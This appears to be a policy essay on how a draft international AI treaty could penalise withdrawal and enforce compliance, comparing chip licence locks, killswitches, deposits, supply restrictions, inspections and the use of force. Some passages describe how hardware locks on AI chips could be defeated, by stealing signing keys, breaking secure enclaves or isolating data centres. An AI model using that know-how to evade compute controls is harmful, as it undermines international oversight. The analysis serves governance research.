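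Drafters of an AI treaty could instead make a departing state lose something unless other governments agree to spare it. If those governments hesitated or disagreed, the state would still suffer the loss. The table classifies the main ways of penalizing withdrawal by whether they work like this.

| Means | What the leaver loses | What others must do after the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling duty | Large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Nothing, if the leaver did the work during its notice period |
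| Exposure to protective action | Safety from sabotage or attack | At least one government must decide to act |
| Chips that need regular approval | The use of its chips | Nothing; they stop approving |
| Mutual shut-off devices | The use of its chips | A rival must send the command |
| Data centres in third countries | The data centres | The host must seize or close them |
| Supply reserved for members | New chips, equipment and services | Exporting states must keep refusing to sell |
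| Deposit | Money or other assets | The holder must follow its instructions |
| Penalties agreed in advance | Trade or access, depending on the list | Each state must apply them |

### Removing the chips before the exit

Under Article XV of the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI, a departing state has to give up its large clusters and related assets during its twelve months' notice, either by handing them over to control that the executive council approves or by making them permanently unusable. The requirement covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, along with assets such as advanced chipmaking machines. The drafters acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they found in older treaties.

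A state with 100,000 H100s would lose about $3 billion worth of chips by leaving, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would also lose every permitted service that ran on its chips.

If the state complies, nobody has to do anything after it leaves. But a state that leaves in order to race has a strong reason to keep its chips, while a law-abiding state that left for another reason would bear the full burden. The draft also does not settle what happens if the notice period ends and the chips are still running. Lawyers had the same argument about North Korea's short notice. Drafters could avoid it by stating that no exit takes effect until inspectors have certified the required work. A state that kept its chips would then still be a member in open breach, and the others could respond to the breach.

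This rule places little direct burden on members that stay. But they have to accept that any member that leaves will start again from almost nothing, even if it left because a state outside the treaty had begun to catch up.

### Remaining a target after leaving

Article XV of the draft also leaves a former member exposed to protective actions, which can include sabotage and air strikes, if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the first UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent.

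The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Security Council drew its authority from the UN Charter and North Korea was still a member of the UN. A treaty among some states cannot give them a right to attack a state outside it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the right of self-defence, but many governments would dispute that claim if the danger were a training run. The clause has a firmer effect on members, who promise not to retaliate against a member that takes such action within the rules.

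To impose this cost, a government must make the very hard political decision to sabotage or attack another country, and few would do that to the United States or China. The remaining members also risk war, and they may end up knowing less about the target country than before, as the IAEA did about Iran's uranium after the 2025 attacks.

### Chips that need regular approval

Scher and colleagues briefly mention a different approach, in which all new AI chips would contain a lock that stops them from working without a licence approved by several parties. If a country left the treaty, the others would stop approving its licences.

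*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that such a licence could be a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. The chip does not have to be online. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone could deliver the licence on a physical drive.

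A state that leaves the treaty cannot keep its chips running by cutting the connection, because each chip stops unless somebody renews its licence. The difficulty is deciding how long each licence should last. At the ideal speeds used earlier, 100,000 chips could finish a training run 100 times the proposed cap in 12 days. A state that received 30-day licences and left the next day would have time for two such runs. Limiting licences by operations instead of days makes little difference, since the same chips would use up 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours. Licences short enough to stop a state that leaves suddenly would need renewal several times a day. If a state gives proper notice, the others could set its last licences to expire on the day it leaves.

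If every party must approve the chips' continued operation, any one of them can shut down a compliant member's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Requiring only a majority reduces that risk, but a withdrawing state with enough allies may then keep its chips running.

#### What exists and what does not

Manufacturers have built some of the parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The H100 already has keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture, a start-up check that accepts only signed firmware, and counters that track how many operations it performs. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock later, a commercial arrangement similar to a licence, although those customers are not using a government's resources to break the lock.

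Nobody has built a technical mechanism that could hold a state to a treaty. Ansari rates off-switches built into chips as still needing research and development, and approval by several parties as speculative because no prototype exists. Designers still have to decide who holds the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what a chip does when one of the signatories doesn't respond.

Two designs are the most developed on paper. The first, by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and stops it when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 1 per cent of the transistors in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat blocks all over the chip, but no sealed casing protects them.

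The second design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It seals the AI chip in a casing with a separate processor that monitors the chip and can block forbidden uses. If someone breaks in, the device can wipe its secrets and permanently disable the chip. The casing is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but a successful attack on it defeats the whole device.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely enough. It would therefore be more than five years before a treaty signed now could rely on them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the main flexHEG design would take two to five years, though they report low confidence in most of their figures and assume political will like that in the United States after 9/11.

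Firmware updates could add licences to existing chips sooner, perhaps in one to three years. Scher and Thiergart think these licences are very unlikely to be secure against a state, although security cameras in the data centre might partly make up for this.

Older chips without any lock would remain. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of these chips, followed by a recall to fit some with the new device. They expect the census to find most of the chips, because a few companies own them, but think it would be hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre. A country that can make its own chips could also leave the treaty and start making them without the lock.

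#### The security risks of a lock

A device that can stop a country's AI chips is a target for attack. Anyone who stole the signing keys could keep the chips running in a country that had left the treaty, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down the chips of a country that was complying. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break SGX, Intel's technology for protecting programs in a sealed part of the processor, so a new lock on AI chips could be broken too.

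The designers of the licence mechanism may be a threat. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and worry that one bloc could hide a flaw in the mechanism that let it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. They propose that each bloc supply its own security processor, and that the device lock unless both processors agree. In their illustration, the extra processor raises the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

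Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they tested one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

Some of these risks come from giving anyone the power to shut down particular chips. Aarne and Petrie distinguish this discretionary power from a fixed set of rules that applies to every device in the same way. A fixed rule could still work after a state left the treaty. If every chip had a lock that blocked training runs above the cap, whoever owned it, a state that left would keep its chips and every permitted use of them, but the lock would still block larger runs without anyone having to withhold a signature. The state could then take as long as it liked to break the lock, so the rule would delay such runs rather than prevent them permanently. Governments would still find it much easier to accept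 than a switch controlled by a rival.

### Mutual shut-off devices

Scher and colleagues also suggest that American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's large clusters, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's.

A switch of this kind works only if it receives a command, which makes it weaker than an expiring licence. A state planning to leave could first cut the data centre off from outside signals, so the other side would have to act as soon as it suspected an exit, perhaps on poor evidence. In a crisis, each government would also fear that the other would disable its chips first, and so have a reason to act first. An AI treaty would then add a new way for a dispute over trade or Taiwan to escalate.

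A permanent shutdown also gives up bargaining power, since a state whose chips are already ruined has less reason to rejoin the treaty. A switch that suspended the chips and could restore them would do less harm if used by mistake. But the basic objection, which Ansari regards as political, would remain, because many governments will not accept that someone abroad can turn off their computers.

A cooperative state could use a simpler method. Scher and Thiergart point out that a data centre can prove it isn't training a model by disconnecting its main and backup power. Inspectors could confirm this by checking the power supply or using cameras. This would help a government show restraint while negotiating its exit, but would not constrain one that was unwilling to stop training.

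### Data centres in third countries

Scher and colleagues also suggest, in one sentence, that members move key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. This would require no new chips and could start as soon as the host country and the owners agreed.

The nuclear deal with Iran included something similar. In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. When the deal broke down, Iran could not get that uranium back and had to enrich more. Moving the material abroad therefore delayed Iran but did not prevent it from rebuilding its stock.

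If a country left the treaty, the host government would have to act, possibly against a much stronger country. A host allied with the departing country might refuse, while one allied with its rival might seize the chips on a pretext. Using two hosts could reduce that risk, with each side placing its chips in a country the other trusts.

This would be a constant burden on honest members. Their companies would depend on another country's courts, power supply and security, and governments would have to keep military and other secret work at home. The host could also become a target in a war it had no part in. Seizing the building would not recover copies of the models that the owner had already taken out.

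### Supply reserved for members

Members could also agree to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to one another. In MIRI's draft, this restriction is meant to attract new members as well as keep existing ones from leaving. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes access to members' data centres for permitted uses, technical help for poorer countries, and bans on importing AI services developed outside the treaty.

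The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. According to notes on the draft from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book warning of human extinction from superintelligence, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

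Cutting off a former member's supply of AI chips would hurt it slowly. AI chips typically last only a few years before they wear out or become obsolete, so its stock would shrink, but it could keep using the chips it had in the meantime. A state that planned its exit would stockpile chips first.

Chipmaking equipment is a bigger worry than chips, because a factory can produce chips for many years. The website's notes describe the danger that a country could join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help and then leave. The draft therefore presumes approval for sales of chips between members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. This would make it harder for members to build their own factories, even if they never meant to leave.

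Cutting off a departing country's chip supply would require governments to keep refusing a customer who may be rich and friendly, and companies to give up the sales. Ansari notes that buyers have already evaded American chip controls through third countries, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that shared export controls would hold if a member later decided to break them. A country that imports all its chips would suffer most from leaving, while the United States could count on many of the companies involved. China is trying to copy each stage of the supply chain, and Ansari warns that production may stay this concentrated only for about as long as it takes to develop the locks.

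Even so, supply, unlike the other means, benefits a state every year it stays, so the rule makes membership more attractive as well as penalizing exit.

### Deposits and penalties agreed in advance

A deposit is the simplest exit cost to describe. Each member would place money or other assets with a neutral holder and lose them if it left. The holder would follow clear instructions and have no vote. If members received the interest on their deposits, the deposit would cost a member that stayed only the use of the money.

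The United States and Iran set up an account with some of these features when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. They placed $1 billion of Iranian money with a Dutch bank to pay awards to American claimants, and Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The money already in the account paid claims, but Iran later let the balance stay below that minimum. A deposit is therefore safest if members pay it in full at the start.

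The main weakness of a deposit is that its size is hard to set. An amount that a large economy would notice losing might be more than a small one could pay, so deposits would have to vary with the size of each member's AI industry. A state that expected to gain a decisive military advantage by leaving would give up almost any sum. Governments may also hesitate to leave assets abroad after Western countries froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. They would want the treaty to bar the holder from freezing or seizing the deposit for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

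Members can also agree on penalties in advance. They keep their assets but promise to impose a fixed list of measures on any country that leaves, which could include tariffs, a ban on its AI services or the end of scientific cooperation. Without such a list, members would have to negotiate the penalty while the departing country offered each of them a reason to accept a weaker one.

MIRI's draft treaty lists measures against violations, but a state that gave notice and met the draft's conditions for withdrawal would not have committed one. If the executive council finds a breach, it may order extra monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The council does not have to do any of this, and if its only two members were the United States and China, neither could be outvoted unless the rules barred the accused from taking part.

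The snapback procedure for Iran shows that sanctions can return without a vote to reimpose them, but they hurt only if customs officers and banks enforce them. Members of an AI treaty could make enforcement more likely by writing the penalties into their own laws when they join, as Ford proposed for the NPT. A president or parliament could still change the law later, but would have to do so openly.

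### An example with two costs

The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how these losses add up. In the five-year treaty described earlier, a state that preferred to have no treaty gained 96 units in the 48 months after the treaty collapsed. Suppose a state expects the same gain from leaving, has a deposit of 60 units, and would lose 50 units, spread evenly over the 48 months, if it lost its chip supply.

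| What the leaver expects to lose | Total cost | Net result of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit only | 60 | +36 |
| Deposit and chip supply | 110 | −14 |
| Deposit, and a 60 per cent chance of losing chip supply | 90 | +6 |
| Deposit, and chip supply after an 18-month stockpile runs out | 91 | +5 |

Losing the deposit would not be enough to keep the state in the treaty, because it would still come out 36 ahead by leaving. If it also lost its chip supply, it would end up 14 behind and do better to stay.

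The last two rows show how easily the combination fails. If the state thinks suppliers might not go through with a cut-off, it will count only part of the loss, and it will leave unless it puts the chance of a real cut-off above 72 per cent. A stockpile can also make leaving worthwhile, and in this example 14 months' worth of chips is enough. A smaller but certain penalty can therefore deter better than a larger one that depends on a vote. If the state thinks a penalty of 150 has a one in three chance of being applied, it will give it no more weight than a certain penalty of 50.

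The example also assumes the state can estimate its gain. If it believed that leaving would give it superintelligence first, it might put the gain in the thousands, and no deposit or loss of trade would match that. These measures work best against a state that wants a commercial or modest military lead.

### Whether great powers would agree

The most serious objection is that the United States and China, the two states that matter most, would refuse. The United States would be very unlikely to let China decide whether American data centres can run.

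Great powers have accepted mutual vulnerability before, in the ABM Treaty. But neither side had to let the other's officials install anything in its missiles, and the United States eventually withdrew. Licences and shut-off devices would require more trust than that treaty did, and would come into use only several years after signature.

Supply rules are more realistic. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so it could offer China wider access for joining the treaty and withdraw it if China left. The United States would face no comparable penalty for leaving unless Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea were willing to stop supplying it. Without that commitment, China would have more to lose by leaving, so it would probably ask for something in return, such as American data centres in a country it trusts.

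The measures that would bind a great power most tightly are therefore the ones it is least likely to accept, and those it might accept would leave it fairly free to withdraw. The MIRI drafters assume that leaders will one day fear superintelligence enough to accept stricter terms. If that happens, the stricter measures will be useful only if someone has already developed them.

### Whether high exit costs would keep states out

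States join treaties partly because they can leave, as Helfer argued, so making exit costly should deter some of them from joining. The effect depends on a government's estimate of the chance that it will want to leave. If it puts that chance at one in ten, an exit cost of 110 is an expected cost of 11 when it joins. It would accept that cost if it valued the other members' firmer commitment at more than 11.

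That commitment probably has some value, since Peacock and colleagues found a preference for longer notice periods in environmental agreements. Nobody knows whether this holds for a technology as valuable as AI.

A deposit burdens a new member from the first day, while reserved supply benefits it immediately. A treaty could start with reserved supply and add the deposit in yearly instalments as inspectors gained experience. A state would then risk little by joining, but members could also leave with little loss in the first years, when they trusted each other least. A bar on early withdrawal would partly offset this weakness.

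### Whether a state with a good reason would be trapped

A member may have a sound reason to leave, most obviously if a state outside the treaty is about to overtake it. Financial costs would not prevent such a state from leaving. If it valued leaving at 200, it would pay the 110 in the example and leave.

Costs in equipment are different because a member that had to destroy its chips, or whose licences lapsed, would leave without the means to respond to a state outside the treaty. The dismantling duty in MIRI's draft therefore defeats the main legitimate purpose of its withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues would probably accept this, since they think no state should build superintelligence for any reason. Governments that disagree would see the clause as a right with no practical use.

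Members could reduce the problem by making the cost depend on what a state does after leaving. It would get its deposit back if it stayed under the cap and admitted inspectors for, say, three years, and lose it otherwise. Nobody would have to judge its motives, and a state that left because it distrusted the treaty body or resented the fees would pay little if it met these conditions. The treaty would have to say that the duty to admit inspectors continues after withdrawal, so that it did not end with membership as North Korea's safeguards did.

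This would not help a state that needs to exceed the cap to protect itself. The members would have to agree to raise the cap before that state left. If they refused, it would have to choose between accepting the full consequences of leaving and letting the outsider overtake it.

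## Steps between suspicion and exit in an AI treaty

The losses that discourage a cheat from leaving a treaty also discourage the members it has cheated. Under MIRI's draft, an injured state that left would have to give up its large chip clusters. It therefore needs a way to respond without leaving the treaty.

Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent said the dialogue behind it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. But each government chooses what to report, and nothing announced so far obliges either to answer the other's questions.

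### From a question to a finding

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, any member can raise a concern about another, and must share it with the Executive Council and with the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the drafters borrowed much of the procedure, allows ten days for clarification. They shortened the deadline because AI advances so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

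If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve the inspection by consensus. The accused state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

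If the Council finds a violation, it can choose among the measures described earlier, from extra monitoring to a call for sanctions. It can also recommend protective actions under Article XII, such as sabotage, the seizure of chips or air strikes. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the treaty to develop superintelligence may take such actions without the Council's recommendation, if they are necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

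| Step | Time limit | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern | None | Nobody |
| Acknowledgement, then clarification | 36 hours, then five days from the concern | The accused, by not answering or by answering badly |
| Challenge inspection | 24 hours for access, but none for the Council's decision | Either Council member |
| Finding of a violation | None | Either Council member |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, call for sanctions | None | Either Council member |
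| One state's own trade or visa restrictions | None | Nobody |
| Protective action | None | Nobody beforehand; the Council reviews it afterwards |

The milder collective steps therefore need the consent of both powers, while one government can start the most violent step alone.

### The two-power veto

The procedure could work well against a third country, because the United States and China would both want to stop a newcomer. It works badly when one of them accuses the other, because the accused power can withhold consent to an inspection and the draft does not bar it from voting on a finding against itself.

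The text requires consensus for "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word, so a lawyer might argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and doesn't need consensus. But a great power would be unlikely to accept a conviction that rested on that reading.

Barring the accused from voting would not help either, because in a Council of two it would leave the accuser as the only judge. A Council of five would still have three members left to vote after the accuser and the accused stood aside, but the two original members would have to agree to enlarge the Council.

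Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 members of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The AI draft's inspection is modeled on this one, but a single objection is enough to prevent it. The convention's default is better, but it does not guarantee that states will use the procedure. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

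Both powers would still have the evidence despite a veto, because the technical body must give them everything it collects and each also runs its own verification effort. Washington concluded without a ruling that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal. But the injured power would lose a shared judgement that could persuade other countries to join in sanctions. It would still have its own trade measures, though it might have used them up in earlier disputes. After that, it would have to tolerate the violation, leave the treaty or attack.

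### Ways around the veto

#### Findings by the technical body

A treaty could let its technical experts establish the facts and leave penalties to governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would monitor and inspect. It treats inspections as a distant goal, noting that the IAEA approved its model inspection agreement only thirteen years after its founding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause the development of risky models. That authority would apply to developers, so it would not settle an accusation against a government.

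In MIRI's draft, the technical body can gather documents and recommend remedies, but either Council member can veto its decisions. The treaty could exempt factual reports from the veto and require the body to send them to every member. The Director-General would have some protection, because the Council appoints them for four years and can dismiss them only by consensus. A Council member that disliked a report could still block a second term.

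#### A refused inspection as evidence

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, its Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even without proof of diversion. The Board used this rule against North Korea in 1993. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the IAEA's refusal to certify compliance as a kind of veto power, though in North Korea's case the refusal brought no sanctions for thirteen years.

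If a state blocked an inspection, an AI treaty could similarly let the other members proceed as if the suspected run had taken place. MIRI's draft has no such rule. It presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, but this covers only the run's purpose, not whether it happened. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a related argument by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that developers should have to show that their models are safe.

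The main objection to presuming a violation when a state refuses an inspection is that the state may be protecting other secrets, as Iraq was in the 1990s. The presumption should therefore lead only to measures that the accused state can end quickly, either by admitting the inspectors or by disconnecting the site's power while they watch from outside.

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that in extreme cases the accuser could take the harsher interim step of demanding that the accused switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. They acknowledge that this could be very expensive. A shutdown would also give assurance only about declared data centres, so it would not stop a hidden one.

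#### Limited suspension

A member could also start a limited suspension on its own. Articles XI and XII of the draft do not mention this option, which comes from general treaty law, above all Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. Article 60 leaves open how much an injured party may do and for how long, but an AI treaty could settle both points beforehand. The injured state might raise its own cap by the amount of the suspected violation, for a fixed time, while meeting all its other obligations.

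The draft contains a milder measure, which it does not present as enforcement. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a hundredth of the cap, needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse. A country that suspected a violation could stop approving the other's lawful runs until it got an inspection. The accused country would probably do the same in return, so both would train less.

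### A suspected training run

Suppose that A and B are the two Council members, and that A's satellites find an undeclared building in B with a floor area of about 2,000 square metres. It has rows of cooling towers that would normally serve a much larger building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that a site like this could hold 10,000 H100 chips and draw about 10 megawatts, and considers this about the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find. That threshold comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. With active concealment, the paper cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 chips.

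Suppose A raises its concern on the day a training run begins. At the ideal speeds used earlier, the run passes the cap after 28 hours, before B has to acknowledge the concern. By the fifth day, when B's explanation is due, the run is at more than four times the cap. If the Council approves an inspection on the sixth day and B uses its full 24 hours, the run is at six times the cap when inspectors enter. Real runs would be slower, but A would also be unlikely to notice the site on the first day.

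A's pictures show a building that uses a great deal of power, which could be a cryptocurrency mine. A doesn't need to prove what the chips inside were computing, because the draft forbids clusters of this size outside declared facilities. If inspectors find 10,000 chips, B has broken the treaty. The size of the run is harder to establish because B could erase the records. An insider might supply them, and the draft promises asylum to people who report violations.

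B could respond to A's concern in three ways:

- B shows that the building has another use, and the matter ends.
- B says that a company built the data centre without permission. The draft obliges a state that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it, so B can correct the violation without confessing to it, even if it knew all along.
- B denies everything and blocks the inspection, and the Council can do nothing more.

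The second possibility is a good reason to have a clarification step even when the accuser is sure of its evidence. A government will find it easier to blame a company in the first week than after months of public denials.

#### Matching the run

If B refuses the inspection, A could announce that it is raising its own cap to six times the normal level for 30 days. The time limit could follow the draft's emergency rule, under which the Director-General can change the cap immediately but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it.

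A would have to estimate how far B had exceeded the cap. The same 10,000 chips would reach six times the cap in a week but 26 times in a month, and A may not know when B started. The treaty could limit A's increase to the amount of computing the site could have done in the days for which A has evidence. Otherwise each side would have a reason to exaggerate the other's violation.

The size of the allowance matters much more than the 30 days. If A has 100,000 chips in its declared data centres, it could use up an allowance of six times the cap in 17 hours. It could not undo the run if the building turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine, because it would still have the model and what its engineers had learned. A should therefore have to wait, perhaps two weeks, between announcing the higher cap and using it, so that B has time to prevent the run by admitting inspectors. A should also do the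 run at a declared site with B's inspectors present, so that B can see it stays within the announced limit.

B might call A's run a violation and respond by raising its own cap. To prevent a chain of increases, the treaty could provide that a suspension within these rules never justifies another. That would not stop a government determined to race, but the other parties could see which side had gone further than the rules allowed.

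Scher and colleagues would have a more basic objection to matching, because they believe that a race to superintelligence has no winner. In their view, a second run above the cap would add to the danger without making A safer. Matching suits a treaty whose members mainly fear falling behind one another. If they fear the technology itself, withholding approval is a better response because it puts nobody else above the cap.

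#### Leaving immediately

If A gave notice of withdrawal under MIRI's draft, it would have to obey the cap for another twelve months. In that time, B's hidden site could perform more than 300 times as many operations as the cap allows for a single run. With the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, it could perform about 100 times as many. A would also leave the treaty without its large clusters, so it would have less computing power than it needed to catch up.

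| | Withholding approval | Matching the run | Withdrawing on twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence A needs | Enough to justify a refusal in public | Evidence of the site, its capacity and how long it has run | None under the clause, though allies will ask for some |
| What A can undo | Nearly everything, apart from delays to B's research | The higher cap, but not a model already trained | The notice, until it takes effect, but not the destruction of chips |
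| What A gains | Pressure on B | A model trained at a similar scale | Freedom from the cap after a year, without large clusters |
| How escalation could start | B refuses approvals too | B raises its own cap again | Other members give notice to protect themselves |

A should probably begin by withholding approval, and match the run only if B still refuses an inspection and the treaty is meant to preserve a balance. Withholding approval would put little pressure on B if it had moved all its important work to the hidden site. Matching the run would at least stop B from gaining a lead. Withdrawal is the easiest step to justify legally, but in this example it does the least for A.

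### Whether to permit force in advance

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave the use of force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. They mention it because they think that the treaty depends on deterrence and that a cheating government will be more cautious if it knows what could follow. They also want force available against a government that wrongly thinks superintelligence would benefit it.

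Spelling out the permission also lets them limit it. A state that takes protective action must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other members' promise not to retaliate covers only measured action, and the Council reviews each case.

Most of these limits are weak when a Council member uses force. The attacking state judges its own evidence beforehand and could later veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. It could also skip sanctions and diplomacy by claiming an emergency, and almost any suspected run would qualify because a large cluster can pass the cap within hours. The draft presumes that an unauthorised run above the cap aims at superintelligence, so the attacker would not have to prove that aim, which is the most serious part of its accusation.

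The drafters cite Operation Desert Fox, the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, as one precedent for action against a state that obstructed inspectors, but Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes by then. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, relying on earlier Security Council resolutions for their legal authority, and found no stockpiles of the weapons they had warned about. A standing permission in an AI treaty could likewise let a government claim legal authority to act on a mistaken suspicion.

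A more favourable case is Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria, which Aarne and Petrie cite among examples of intelligence agencies finding hidden nuclear sites. The IAEA investigated after the attack and concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria did not retaliate, and Israel's official silence about the strike for more than ten years may have made that easier. MIRI's draft requires a public statement, which would discourage false pretexts but could also make it harder for a state to hold back as Syria did.

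Permission to attack probably adds least to deterrence where deterrence matters most. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a treaty clause would not make an attack by either on the other's data centres much more believable. The threat is more believable against weaker countries, but the two Council members could already work together to impose sanctions on those countries or cut off their chip supply. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it thinks necessary for its security. If so, a state that cheats has reason to fear an attack even without Article XII.

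The limits on force are therefore worth more than the permission to use it. A treaty could keep the limits and leave out the permission, so that a state that attacked would have to justify its claim of self-defence under general international law. It could also forbid members to use force against one another until the accused state had refused an inspection and the technical body had reported on the evidence. For that rule to hold in an emergency, the inspection would have to take place within a day or two, so neither power could have a veto over it.
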